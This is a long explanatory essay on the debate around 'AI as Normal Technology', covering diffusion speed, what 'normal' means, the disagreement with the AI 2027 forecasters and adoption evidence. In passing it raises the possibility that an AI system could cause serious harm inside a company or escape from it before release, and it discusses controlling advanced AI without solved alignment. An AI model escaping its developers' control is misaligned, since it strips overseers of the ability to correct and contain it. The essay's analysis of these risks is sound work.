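*AI as Normal Technology* states that "even transformative, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet are 'normal'". It opposes the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also stresses that Narayanan and Kapoor never called AI boring or unimportant.

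The term "normal technology" covers a wide range of effects. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does today. He notes that the internet had only small effects on productivity and helped people in most jobs rather than replacing them, though it devastated some professions. He also predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares that change to the industrial revolution, which he calls a "near-total redefinition of work". Two economists could both treat AI as a normal technology, but one who based a productivity forecast on the internet would get a far lower figure than one who based it on the industrial revolution.

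Narayanan also does not expect AI to far outperform people at most tasks. Computers beat humans at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but he thinks most tasks are different. There may be an intrinsic limit to how good a piece of writing can be. In medical research, progress often depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, and even a much cleverer researcher would need experiments to get it. If most valuable work is more like chess than he thinks, AI could matter much more than any earlier technology, even if it spread just as slowly.

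### The economic and safety arguments

In *A guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are "largely different", so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend. They don't think this kind of control looks particularly hard.

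Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its risks could justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can cause harm with a technology before organisations adopt it. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can withstand attacks. When worms began to spread through computer networks, for example, people responded by fixing software faster and paying for reports of its flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers.

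This concession makes the first step of their argument less reassuring. Even if AI causes harm only when somebody uses it, a single user may be enough. A capability could therefore be dangerous soon after deployment, long before it is widely used.

The first step is also unclear about what counts as deployment. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment, but they drop that word in their September 2025 restatement. AI companies use AI in their own research before releasing it. If this counts as deployment, it is hard to think of an effect of AI that doesn't arise from deployment, so the premise is true almost by definition. If it doesn't count, the premise could be false, because a system could cause serious harm inside a company, or escape from it, before its public release.

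Narayanan and Kapoor's two arguments share one assumption, that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. If this assumption is wrong, AI might overcome barriers to diffusion that earlier technologies could not, and it might also become much harder to control. That may be why they say that, if they are wrong at all, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

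### GPT-5 and the restatement

Many people were disappointed by GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* then surged, and its authors found this strange. *A guide*, published the next month, points out that the paper predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against its view.

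This is right about their causal account, but many readers were choosing between that account and a rival one. The normal technology view includes no forecasts about particular models, but suppose a disappointing release has a 40% chance if that view is true and a 20% chance if progress is very fast, as a rival view holds. A reader who thought the two views equally likely should then think the normal technology view twice as likely as its rival. Those readers had a reason to move towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though only a small one if the release revealed little about the general pace of progress. That was probably the case with GPT-5, since OpenAI had designed it mainly to be easier to use. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough should move readers towards the rival view.

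Narayanan and Kapoor also restated their thesis in a much weaker form. They now say its core is that a long causal chain connects improvements in AI's capabilities to effects on society. The chain gives people many opportunities to shape those effects, so people need to worry less about how fast capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers will find this "almost tautological", and they call it "a very weak claim". They think anyone who shares this causal understanding already agrees with the thesis.

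On that definition, a person could agree that AI is normal technology and still expect it to transform the economy within five years, because a process with many steps can still be quick. The forecast that the transformation will take decades and the confidence about controlling AI are much stronger claims, and neither follows from agreeing that products, habits and laws come between a model and its effects.

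Even the weak claim rules out a company building a system that could transform the world without first learning from wide use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares the essay with *AI 2027*, in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated exchange between research and real-world use. If a company did build such a system without that exchange, their causal account would be wrong, as well as their timetable.

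### What would refute it?

The German-speaking commenter also asked what evidence could refute the thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all count as normal. The question is fair for the causal account, but the original essay contains more definite claims. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities, but they say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology.

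Narayanan and Kapoor tell the *AI 2027* forecasters that 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think human choices could lead to very different futures. Their forecast that change will take decades therefore has few dates that anyone could check, but the adoption figures suggest a possible test. The share of American work hours that generative AI assists rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a little under two years. If the share follows an S-curve towards 100%, it will reach 50% around 2036. If it reached 50% by 2030, and productivity jumped to match, the forecast would look wrong.

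"AI as Normal Technology" makes its most specific prediction about forecasting events such as elections, where it expects that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor think human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, the part that no forecaster could remove with the evidence available. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the best possible reading of the evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses, for an average of 0.21. A good forecaster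 who says 60% averages 0.22. On questions like this, even a vastly more intelligent forecaster could improve on the good one by only 0.01. But people do not know in advance where the limit lies. If an AI beat the best human teams by a wide margin with the same evidence, that would show that humans had been further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

Such a result would count against their view of human abilities, and so against their confidence that people will stay in control, but it would be weak evidence that diffusion is fast. They also expect AI to improve human forecasters, which makes their view harder to disprove. AI alone will struggle to beat human teams if the teams may use equally good AI.

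Narayanan and Kapoor say little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI with less and less human help, because they do not think it will lead to superintelligence. In a note to *A guide*, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they allow that it could speed up AI methods without bound and cause some sudden effects, even if widespread diffusion stayed slow. But they also say their causal account would hold despite self-improvement, because the limits that matter are outside the AI system. These statements are consistent, since they can expect their argument to survive self-improvement and still become less confident in it if self-improvement happens. Self-improvement alone would therefore not refute them, and what happened to the economy afterwards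 would matter more.

The prescription makes the claim even harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI are, *and should be*, external to it. If governments removed those limits and AI then spread very quickly, critics could say that the prediction had failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it depended on advice people had ignored. They may settle some of this in the book they plan to publish in 2027.

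Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to run their own test by expanding the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for comparing AI agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think this capability is necessary for large effects, but not always sufficient. The most informative cases will be fields where agents are clearly capable enough and no law prevents their use. If those fields still take decades to change, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the later stages. If they change within a few years, the comparison with electricity will have failed in the fields that test it most fairly.

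## How have readers understood the word "normal"?

Readers have taken "normal" to mean six different things about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept three of these readings: that AI will spread slowly, that people can control it, and that it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They reject the other three: that AI is unimportant, that it will improve slowly, and that its effects are predictable.

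### Unimportant, or only slow

A librarian at the Internet Archive described the thesis as "plain old, boring, normal technology" when introducing a talk by Kapoor. The economist Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed it as a case for treating AI as "just another, albeit powerful, technology". The Economist asked in a September 2025 headline, "What if artificial intelligence is just a 'normal' technology?", adding a "just" that is not in Narayanan and Kapoor's title.

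In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan contradicts the headline almost immediately. He tells the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI is a transformative technology, perhaps on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "normal" may have misled people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they feared it would not show readers that they were arguing against the belief that AI is an exception to everything people know about technology. They explain that they mean people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

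Whether "normal" sounds dismissive depends on what a reader thinks its opposite is. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with a superintelligent being that escapes human control, so even a remarkable technology like electricity counts as normal. Someone who sees only the headline is more likely to think the opposite is "remarkable".

Some readers take "normal" to imply slow. The AI Futures Project complains that the public has cast the two sides of the debate as the "AI will be slow" people and the "AI will be fast" people, but adds that this is close to the truth. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, applies the word only to adoption. He told a meeting of American intellectual historians that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", which could be true even if the technology's effects were enormous.

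Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal", even if it takes decades. Narayanan replied that AI should be taken seriously, and then turned to timing. If AI transformed the economy within a year or two, he said, governments could not retrain workers fast enough and the usual policies would be useless, but over decades those policies can work. This is a good reason to care about speed, but Mounk had asked about scale. Mounk then proposed separating the two, and said he agreed with Narayanan about speed but was not yet sure they agreed about scale. Narayanan later acknowledged that many of his critics might accept his timescale and still disagree about the scale.

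### Slow to improve

Other readers think the thesis is that AI will stop improving, so the disappointment over GPT-5 seemed to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reading because their forecast does not depend on capabilities stalling.

In November 2025, they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. All of them expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028, which they would not have said if they expected AI to stall.

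### Predictable or controllable

Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, was "deeply sympathetic" to the argument but worried that the word "normal" implies that AI systems behave in understandable ways, like technologies people have seen before. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes this concern in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reading too. They point out that nobody could have predicted the social effects of cars or social media from the machines or the software. Most observers did not foresee how many people would treat chatbots as companions, or that flattering answers might feed some users' delusions. Many people predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this has not materialised. They call AI's social effects over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if capabilities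 do not improve.

They think capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who wrote an essay in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. By their account, he was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he later conceded. One forecaster is a small sample, but if social effects are so hard to foresee, it is also hard to be confident that the large ones will take decades, as they forecast. AI companions, for example, became common within a few years without any firm or court having to reorganise first.

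Narayanan and Kapoor defend "normal" most firmly in the sense that people control AI. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". The trade press has turned this into practical advice. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* advises managers to use their existing methods for governing new software and managing its risks, and to learn from early adopters' mistakes.

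A technology can be controllable in the long run and still hurt many people first. Thompson's examples of what has been normal with past technologies include investment bubbles, monopolies such as Standard Oil, lost jobs, and a period of "safety chaos" before regulation, as in meatpacking and coal mining. Narayanan told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have the same kinds of drawbacks as earlier technologies, including greater inequality.

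Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gives a more political reading in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and asks whether AI has started to work as advertised since then, which she denies, or whether people have grown used to the false claims. To her, "normal" suggests that AI is mundane and that technology can move only in one direction, called progress. She prefers the account of the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America.

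Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own course. But Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with AI's promoters that it "is not going away", which is part of her objection. She worries about how the word "normal" affects people who hear it. A school that is told AI is normal may be less likely to refuse it, whatever Narayanan and Kapoor meant.

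### Systems that could run companies

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum interpreted Narayanan as expecting a far larger change than the word "normal" suggests, and called it a huge misnomer. In an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he had described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that a system able to make most of the decisions in running Apple would have to think much as people do, and would be extraordinary however slowly it arrived.

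The writer gives two reasons why earlier technologies are a poor comparison. First, many philosophers hold that whether something has a mind depends on how it functions, not on what it is made of. If they are right, such a system might well be conscious, and people would have to ask whether they could keep it as an unpaid worker, which nobody had to ask about the internet. Second, when machines replaced muscle power, workers moved into jobs that used their brains. If machines replace brains as well, it is unclear where the workers would go.

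A commenter replied that an executive could delegate to many narrow systems instead. One might set prices and another choose suppliers, and neither would resemble a person. This weakens the argument about consciousness, but a company run mostly by software would still be out of the ordinary.

The post is right about everyday English, but it is weaker as an objection to the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor already count electricity as normal, so an extraordinary result does not contradict them. Their claim about control is easier to challenge, because an executive who approves whatever the AI recommends is formally in charge but may no longer understand the company well enough to overrule it.

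In his conversation with Mounk, Narayanan describes a larger role for people in office work. He divides most such jobs into three layers, which he calls the "decide, execute, deliver sandwich". About a third of a software engineer's work is deciding what to build and how. Another third is writing and fixing the code, and the rest is checking it, fitting it into the customer's systems and answering for it when it fails. He says AI is reducing the time spent on the middle layer, and the outer layers have expanded to fill the time saved. The number of employed software engineers is still growing, though perhaps more slowly than before.

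On those proportions, an AI that did all the coding instantly would let an engineer finish a project in two-thirds of the time, raising output by 50%. If it also made the decisions, the engineer would need only a third of the time, and output would triple. Mounk suggested that people may keep the outer layers only for now, and that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start. Everyone in the profession might use the AI in either case, so adoption figures alone would not show whether output had risen by 50% or tripled.

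### Does the essay understate AI's impact?

Unlike the forum post, which objects to the name, oliviahelens objects to the content of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that they do not believe they are understating AI's impact, but argues that they are. Its evidence includes their points about unreliable models, slow institutions and benchmarks that do not measure usefulness. oliviahelens thinks they make these points to minimise AI's impact.

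The same critic, oliviahelens, says that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion, but this is not relevant to normalcy". These two complaints conflict. If slow diffusion has no bearing on how significant AI is, then describing slow diffusion does not understate its significance. At most, Narayanan and Kapoor have understated the impact AI will have had by some early date, and there oliviahelens largely agrees with them, thinking they are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

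The charge has more force against their view that few real-world tasks are like chess, where AI's speed lets it far outperform people. oliviahelens offers predicting the shapes of proteins as a counterexample. Human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. If many valuable tasks are like this one, Narayanan and Kapoor have underestimated AI's potential, and evidence about how fast people adopt AI would not correct the mistake.

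Part of this disagreement is about what to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who are using AI. oliviahelens calls this true by construction, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Chess shows that a person using AI may do no better than the AI alone. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to oliviahelens, the person had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but expect most work to be different. They could test this expectation in other fields by checking whether people and AI together do better than AI alone.

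oliviahelens also rejects electricity as a comparison. Earlier technologies helped people think, whereas AI imitates thinking, and may therefore need a category of its own. Many predictions of a radical break have been wrong, but a person who relied on that record alone could never expect a change larger than the ones already seen. The critic quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a small river looks mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one.

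This shows that the historical record cannot rule out an exception, but not that AI is one. A pocket calculator also does something that people once did by thinking, and nobody needed a new category for it. The case for putting AI in a new category depends on its capabilities, specifically how much of human thought it can take over.

### "Profoundly abnormal"

The AI Futures Project introduced the phrase "profoundly abnormal technology" to explain why so many doctors and lawyers use chatbots without waiting for their institutions. But it says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about recursive self-improvement. In 2025, its members expected this to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer apply.

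Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automation of AI research would probably increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is no such moment, but compares the process to Mount Everest, whose face is also continuous, though "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year without ever jumping. "Gradual" can mean that there are no jumps or that people have plenty of time to react, and it is reassuring only in the second sense.

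The forecasters also challenge the speed limits on building products. Self-driving cars took two decades of practice on the road, whereas some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. Development time therefore depends on how much a system learns from each hour of experience, and the forecasters see no reason why AI could not come to learn as efficiently as people, or more so. A reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles replied that the comparison is unfair. Learners seem to lean and steer correctly without instruction, perhaps because evolution already equipped them with most of what they need. If so, the teenager's ten hours leave out most of the preparation, which makes human learning less astonishing but does not show that AI must always be slow.

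In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this response to the blogger and forecaster Scott Alexander and reply that it "mostly talks past us". Self-improvement is central to his view but not to theirs, because they think the limits that matter lie outside the AI system. In 2025 they also thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 that concludes from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point and offered to continue in moderated conversations, a format they had already used eight to ten times in a year.

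On human ability, Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is fair. Alexander argued that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made people the best possible forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not claimed that it did. They count tools, training and data as part of human ability, so the limits of the unaided brain do not affect their argument.

On self-improvement, the two sides seem to be answering the same question. The AI Futures Project argues that outside obstacles matter little inside AI companies, which face few regulations and already use their own latest models. It adds that a superintelligent AI could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better AI cannot overcome such obstacles. The two sides directly disagree about what AI capability can do, and evidence of how quickly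 people are adopting today's chatbots cannot settle that disagreement.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor attended a workshop with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the joint statement, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised it until it represented their views.

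Their agreement depends on the idea of *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

They all say that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. People whose task it automates will probably be able to switch to another. Automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because some other part will hold it back. Industries will hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems. A note gives the *AI 2027* view that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, as it approaches human level across most jobs.

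They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They state what would prove them wrong more clearly here than in the original essay, although the point follows closely from the definition. Workers can escape automation by switching tasks only while there are tasks that AI does worse, and with strong AGI there would be almost none.

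Finally, all five think that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. But this is only a minimum, and it covers two different expectations. *AI 2027* treats superintelligence and swarms of structures collecting the sun's energy as possible within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work, with people still directing it.

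The agreement also makes it harder to judge the dispute from current events. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that the normal technology view seemed to fit much of the evidence, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But both camps expected roughly these conditions. The joint statement predicts that the world in early 2029 will probably look basically as it did in 2025. It also says it would not be very surprising if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

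### What they still dispute

Thompson calls the debate "so much more than a war over a word". With the word set aside, these disagreements remain.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| How might strong AGI arise? | Through long interaction with the real world, which limits the pace | Through rapid progress that accelerates once AI automates AI research |
| When? | Not soon; people will still do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years | More likely than not within a decade |
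| What would self-improvement lead to? | Something else, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back | An explosion in capabilities |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about whether AI can do the job | In some cases, how close AI research is to automation |
| Can people control very advanced AI without solving alignment? | Yes, with other safeguards | Probably not, once AI is well beyond human ability |

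Most of these rows concern capability and control. The pace of diffusion matters to the first two because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must be used widely to improve. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so a company could not produce it in a laboratory by making models larger. If they are wrong about that, a company could reach strong AGI while most firms were still working out how to use chatbots.

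*AI 2027* gives dates, so its side of the dispute is easier to check. In November 2025, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Each median was two to four years later than it had been when they published *AI 2027* that April. A median of 2030 means about an even chance of strong AGI by then. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor would give it almost no chance. Someone who thought their view and Kokotajlo's equally likely, and who saw no strong AGI by the end of 2030, should then consider Narayanan and Kapoor's view about twice as likely as Kokotajlo's. That shift would be real but not decisive, and an equally strong test of Lifland's forecast would take until 2035.

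Despite this, they agree on a good deal of policy. All of them say that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that developers should submit to independent audits. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will happen.

### AI as a social technology

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think the argument between these two camps leaves out most of what makes AI important. Farrell quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who rejects both "snake oil" and "normal technology" as ridiculous extremes. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) calls stories about all-powerful AI "not nearly weird enough" because they ignore how strange the world already is.

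Farrell and Shalizi compare language models with markets, bureaucracies and elections, which all condense more knowledge than any one person could hold into something people can act on. A market turns what millions of buyers and sellers know into a price, and a tax office turns a family's circumstances into entries on a form. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing. They say the model creates a social relation between its users and the people who wrote its training text, even though users seem to be dealing only with a machine.

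They therefore judge AI's significance by how it changes institutions and how people deal with one another. Suppose applicants for a welfare benefit start using chatbots to write their appeals, and the office responds by using AI to read them. A calculation of cost savings would include only the time saved, perhaps an hour per letter for the applicant. But the state would also have changed how it hears from its citizens, whether the change took three years or thirty.

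Farrell argues that powerful technologies take a long time to put into practice because they require deep social and economic changes, and people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies partly to reassure readers, but Farrell and Shalizi find the same comparison unsettling. *AI as Social Technology* treats AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. Shalizi had argued in 2010 that the "singularity", the point at which technological change is supposed to overturn human life, had already happened with industrialisation, which brought unpredictable inventions, a disorienting transformation of society, and vast impersonal systems that came to govern people's lives. Electricity was part of that upheaval, so by this standard it was not normal either.

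Farrell and Shalizi's approach offers no way to tell a large effect from a small one. They say that the consequences are impossible to predict and propose to study them as they happen, but Farrell concedes that the social sciences are far from ready to do so. The two also consider it a category error to see language models as self-motivated agents in the making, which *AI 2027* would dispute. Farrell accepts that anyone persuaded by its scenario will regard changes to institutions as "irrelevant froth", since the real question for them is whether any people will be left in a few decades.

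## Does slow adoption show that AI lacks capability?

Generative AI assists about 6% of work hours in the United States. Some people conclude from figures like this that AI cannot yet do most work, and others that most people have not got round to using it. The figure fits both conclusions, because it combines two quantities:

Share of work AI does = share of work AI could do × share of that work for which people have adopted it

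If AI could do 80% of all work and people used it for 5% of that, it would do 4% of all work. If it could do only 5% and people used it for 80% of that, it would also do 4%.

In the first case, AI's share of work could grow from 4% to 80% without any better model. In the second, it would stop at 5% until researchers improved the technology. A rise from 4% to 6% could come from either wider adoption or greater capability. On its own, the 4% shows only that AI can do at least 4% of work.

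The two factors are also linked, because people adopt a tool more readily if it does more for them. Slow adoption is therefore evidence of low capability to the extent that more capable AI would have spread faster, and the dispute is largely about how much faster it would have spread.

### "Cope for missing capabilities"

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks more capable AI would have spread very fast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls blaming slow diffusion for AI's limited use "cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse).

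Patel compares AI with new employees. Companies hire people all the time, even though good applicants are hard to tell from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. AI that matched a human worker would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and draw on what other copies had learned there. An employer that had vetted one copy could start as many more as it liked. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy straight away, and that equally able AI could do the same.

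Patel argues that if AI were that good, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it. He overstates the gap when he says that AI companies earn a ten-thousandth of what they would in that case. In his February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the company's 2025 revenue at $9–10 billion, and Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion. Ten thousand times Anthropic's revenue alone would be nearly twice those wages. But even a gap of a few hundredfold needs explaining.

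Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes people useful. The laboratory would need a custom model for its way of preparing slides and another for the next small task, whereas a person learns each task from experience and a few words of correction.

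Patel has had the same trouble himself. For years he has tried to build AI tools for his podcast, for example to choose the best clips from a transcript. He told Amodei that the models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but that he cannot coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. This is better evidence for his view than the revenue figures, because he is keen to use AI and has no regulator or compliance department to satisfy, so few of the usual barriers to adoption apply. However, his experience covers only one small business and one kind of task.

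His general argument is valid but proves less than he suggests. He argues that AI would have spread quickly if it could fully replace human workers, and since it has not, it cannot. Amodei accepted that conclusion in the interview, saying he does not believe "we're basically at AGI". But the argument does not show that AI that can do *part* of a job would spread quickly. A company can put a new employee into an existing post, but to use AI that can do 60% of the post, somebody has to divide up the work again and decide who checks what. Today's AI, which is of middling ability, may therefore require more reorganisation than weaker or stronger AI would.

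Ability does not remove every barrier for people either. A brilliant surgeon who moves to another country usually needs a licence there before operating.

### Barriers outside the model

Narayanan takes almost the opposite view from Patel. In his keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said AI's economic potential already exists and is "not gated by capability". He expects people to realise it over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving. Unused ability like this is often called a *capability overhang*, though Narayanan does not use the term. On his view, the first factor in the formula is already large and the second is small.

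Narayanan lists four barriers: unreliable AI, the work of connecting it to existing systems, the unwritten knowledge of professions such as medicine and law, and regulation. Unwritten knowledge is also Patel's main concern, but the two classify it differently. If an AI system gives bad advice because it does not know how a particular hospital ward works, Patel would say it lacks the ability to learn this on the job, while Narayanan would say nobody has yet given it the knowledge. Both could be right, since either an AI that learns better or better documentation of the ward would solve the problem.

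Amodei holds a middle position. He described the capability of models as one fast exponential and their spread through the economy as another that follows behind it. He called the spread "not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. A single developer can easily set it up, and start-ups adopt such products many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the product first. Its leaders then have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will use it.

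Since both kinds of company can buy the same product, the months of delay seem to come from slow adoption rather than missing capability. The comparison is imperfect because AI may also be less useful on a large company's old software. Amodei also has a commercial interest in blaming the delay on his customers' paperwork rather than on his product. His other example, the polio vaccine, is harder to dispute. It has worked for decades, yet health workers are still trying to reach the last places where the disease survives.

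Scott Alexander estimates the length of this delay in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and the *diffusion gap* as the time from AGI's arrival until AI does half of all knowledge jobs. In the formula, the first factor starts at 90%, and the gap ends when the second reaches about 56%, because 90% × 56% is about 50%. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten.

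He bases his ten-year estimate on the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, so he halves the figure. He admits this method is rough, and it depends on when PCs became invaluable, which nobody can date precisely. The gap could be shorter because AGI could manage its own introduction. A company that adopts computers needs technicians and security experts, but AGI could do that work and even plan how to train the human staff. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation, though he notes that it has delayed Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years.

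Alexander defines the diffusion gap as starting only when AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs, and he puts the chance of that happening by 2027 at 25%. Today's low rate of use is therefore weak evidence of how long the gap will be. His median estimate is that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will arrive four years after AGI, so he thinks it will probably come while companies are still adopting earlier AI.

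The four forecasts differ in both parts of the formula.

| | When will AI be capable enough? | How long until it is widely used or earns trillions? |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | In the next decade or two | Very quickly |
| Amodei | Probably in one to three years | One or two years, possibly five |
| Alexander | Even chance by 2034 | Even chance within ten years |
| Narayanan | Already, for large economic effects | A couple of decades |

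"Capable enough" means different things in different rows. Narayanan means AI that could transform the economy with people directing it, while the others mean AI that could do nearly all of a knowledge worker's job. Part of his disagreement with Patel therefore comes from their meaning different capabilities.

### Reliability and test scores

AI can pass a test and still be too unreliable to use. Narayanan describes an AI agent that scores 70%. It might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. Most people would much rather have the first kind of agent, but none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two.

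The difference can determine whether the agent is worth using. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and the agent does it almost instantly.

- If the person knows which 70% of tasks the agent can do, they do only the other 30% themselves, which averages 18 minutes a task.
- If the agent fails at random, they have to check everything. With 20 minutes of checking, plus an hour of rework on the 30% that fail, the average is 38 minutes.
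- If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 63 minutes, and they would be better off without the agent.

Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell whether they had succeeded, and avoided irreversible damage when they failed. Accuracy rose sharply in models that three leading companies released over about two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. That figure depends on how the team combined ten to twelve measures. If it is roughly right, the share of work that AI can usefully do has grown much less than one would expect from test scores.

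It is hard to say whether unreliability is a lack of capability or a lack of adaptation. In the example, a more consistent agent would help, but so would an easier way to check its work. Software companies run automatic tests that catch many mistakes, so an error rate that is tolerable in programming can be far too high in a field where an expert has to read every answer. If capability means what AI can do when people use it well, then how capable AI is depends partly on how much checking counts as good use.

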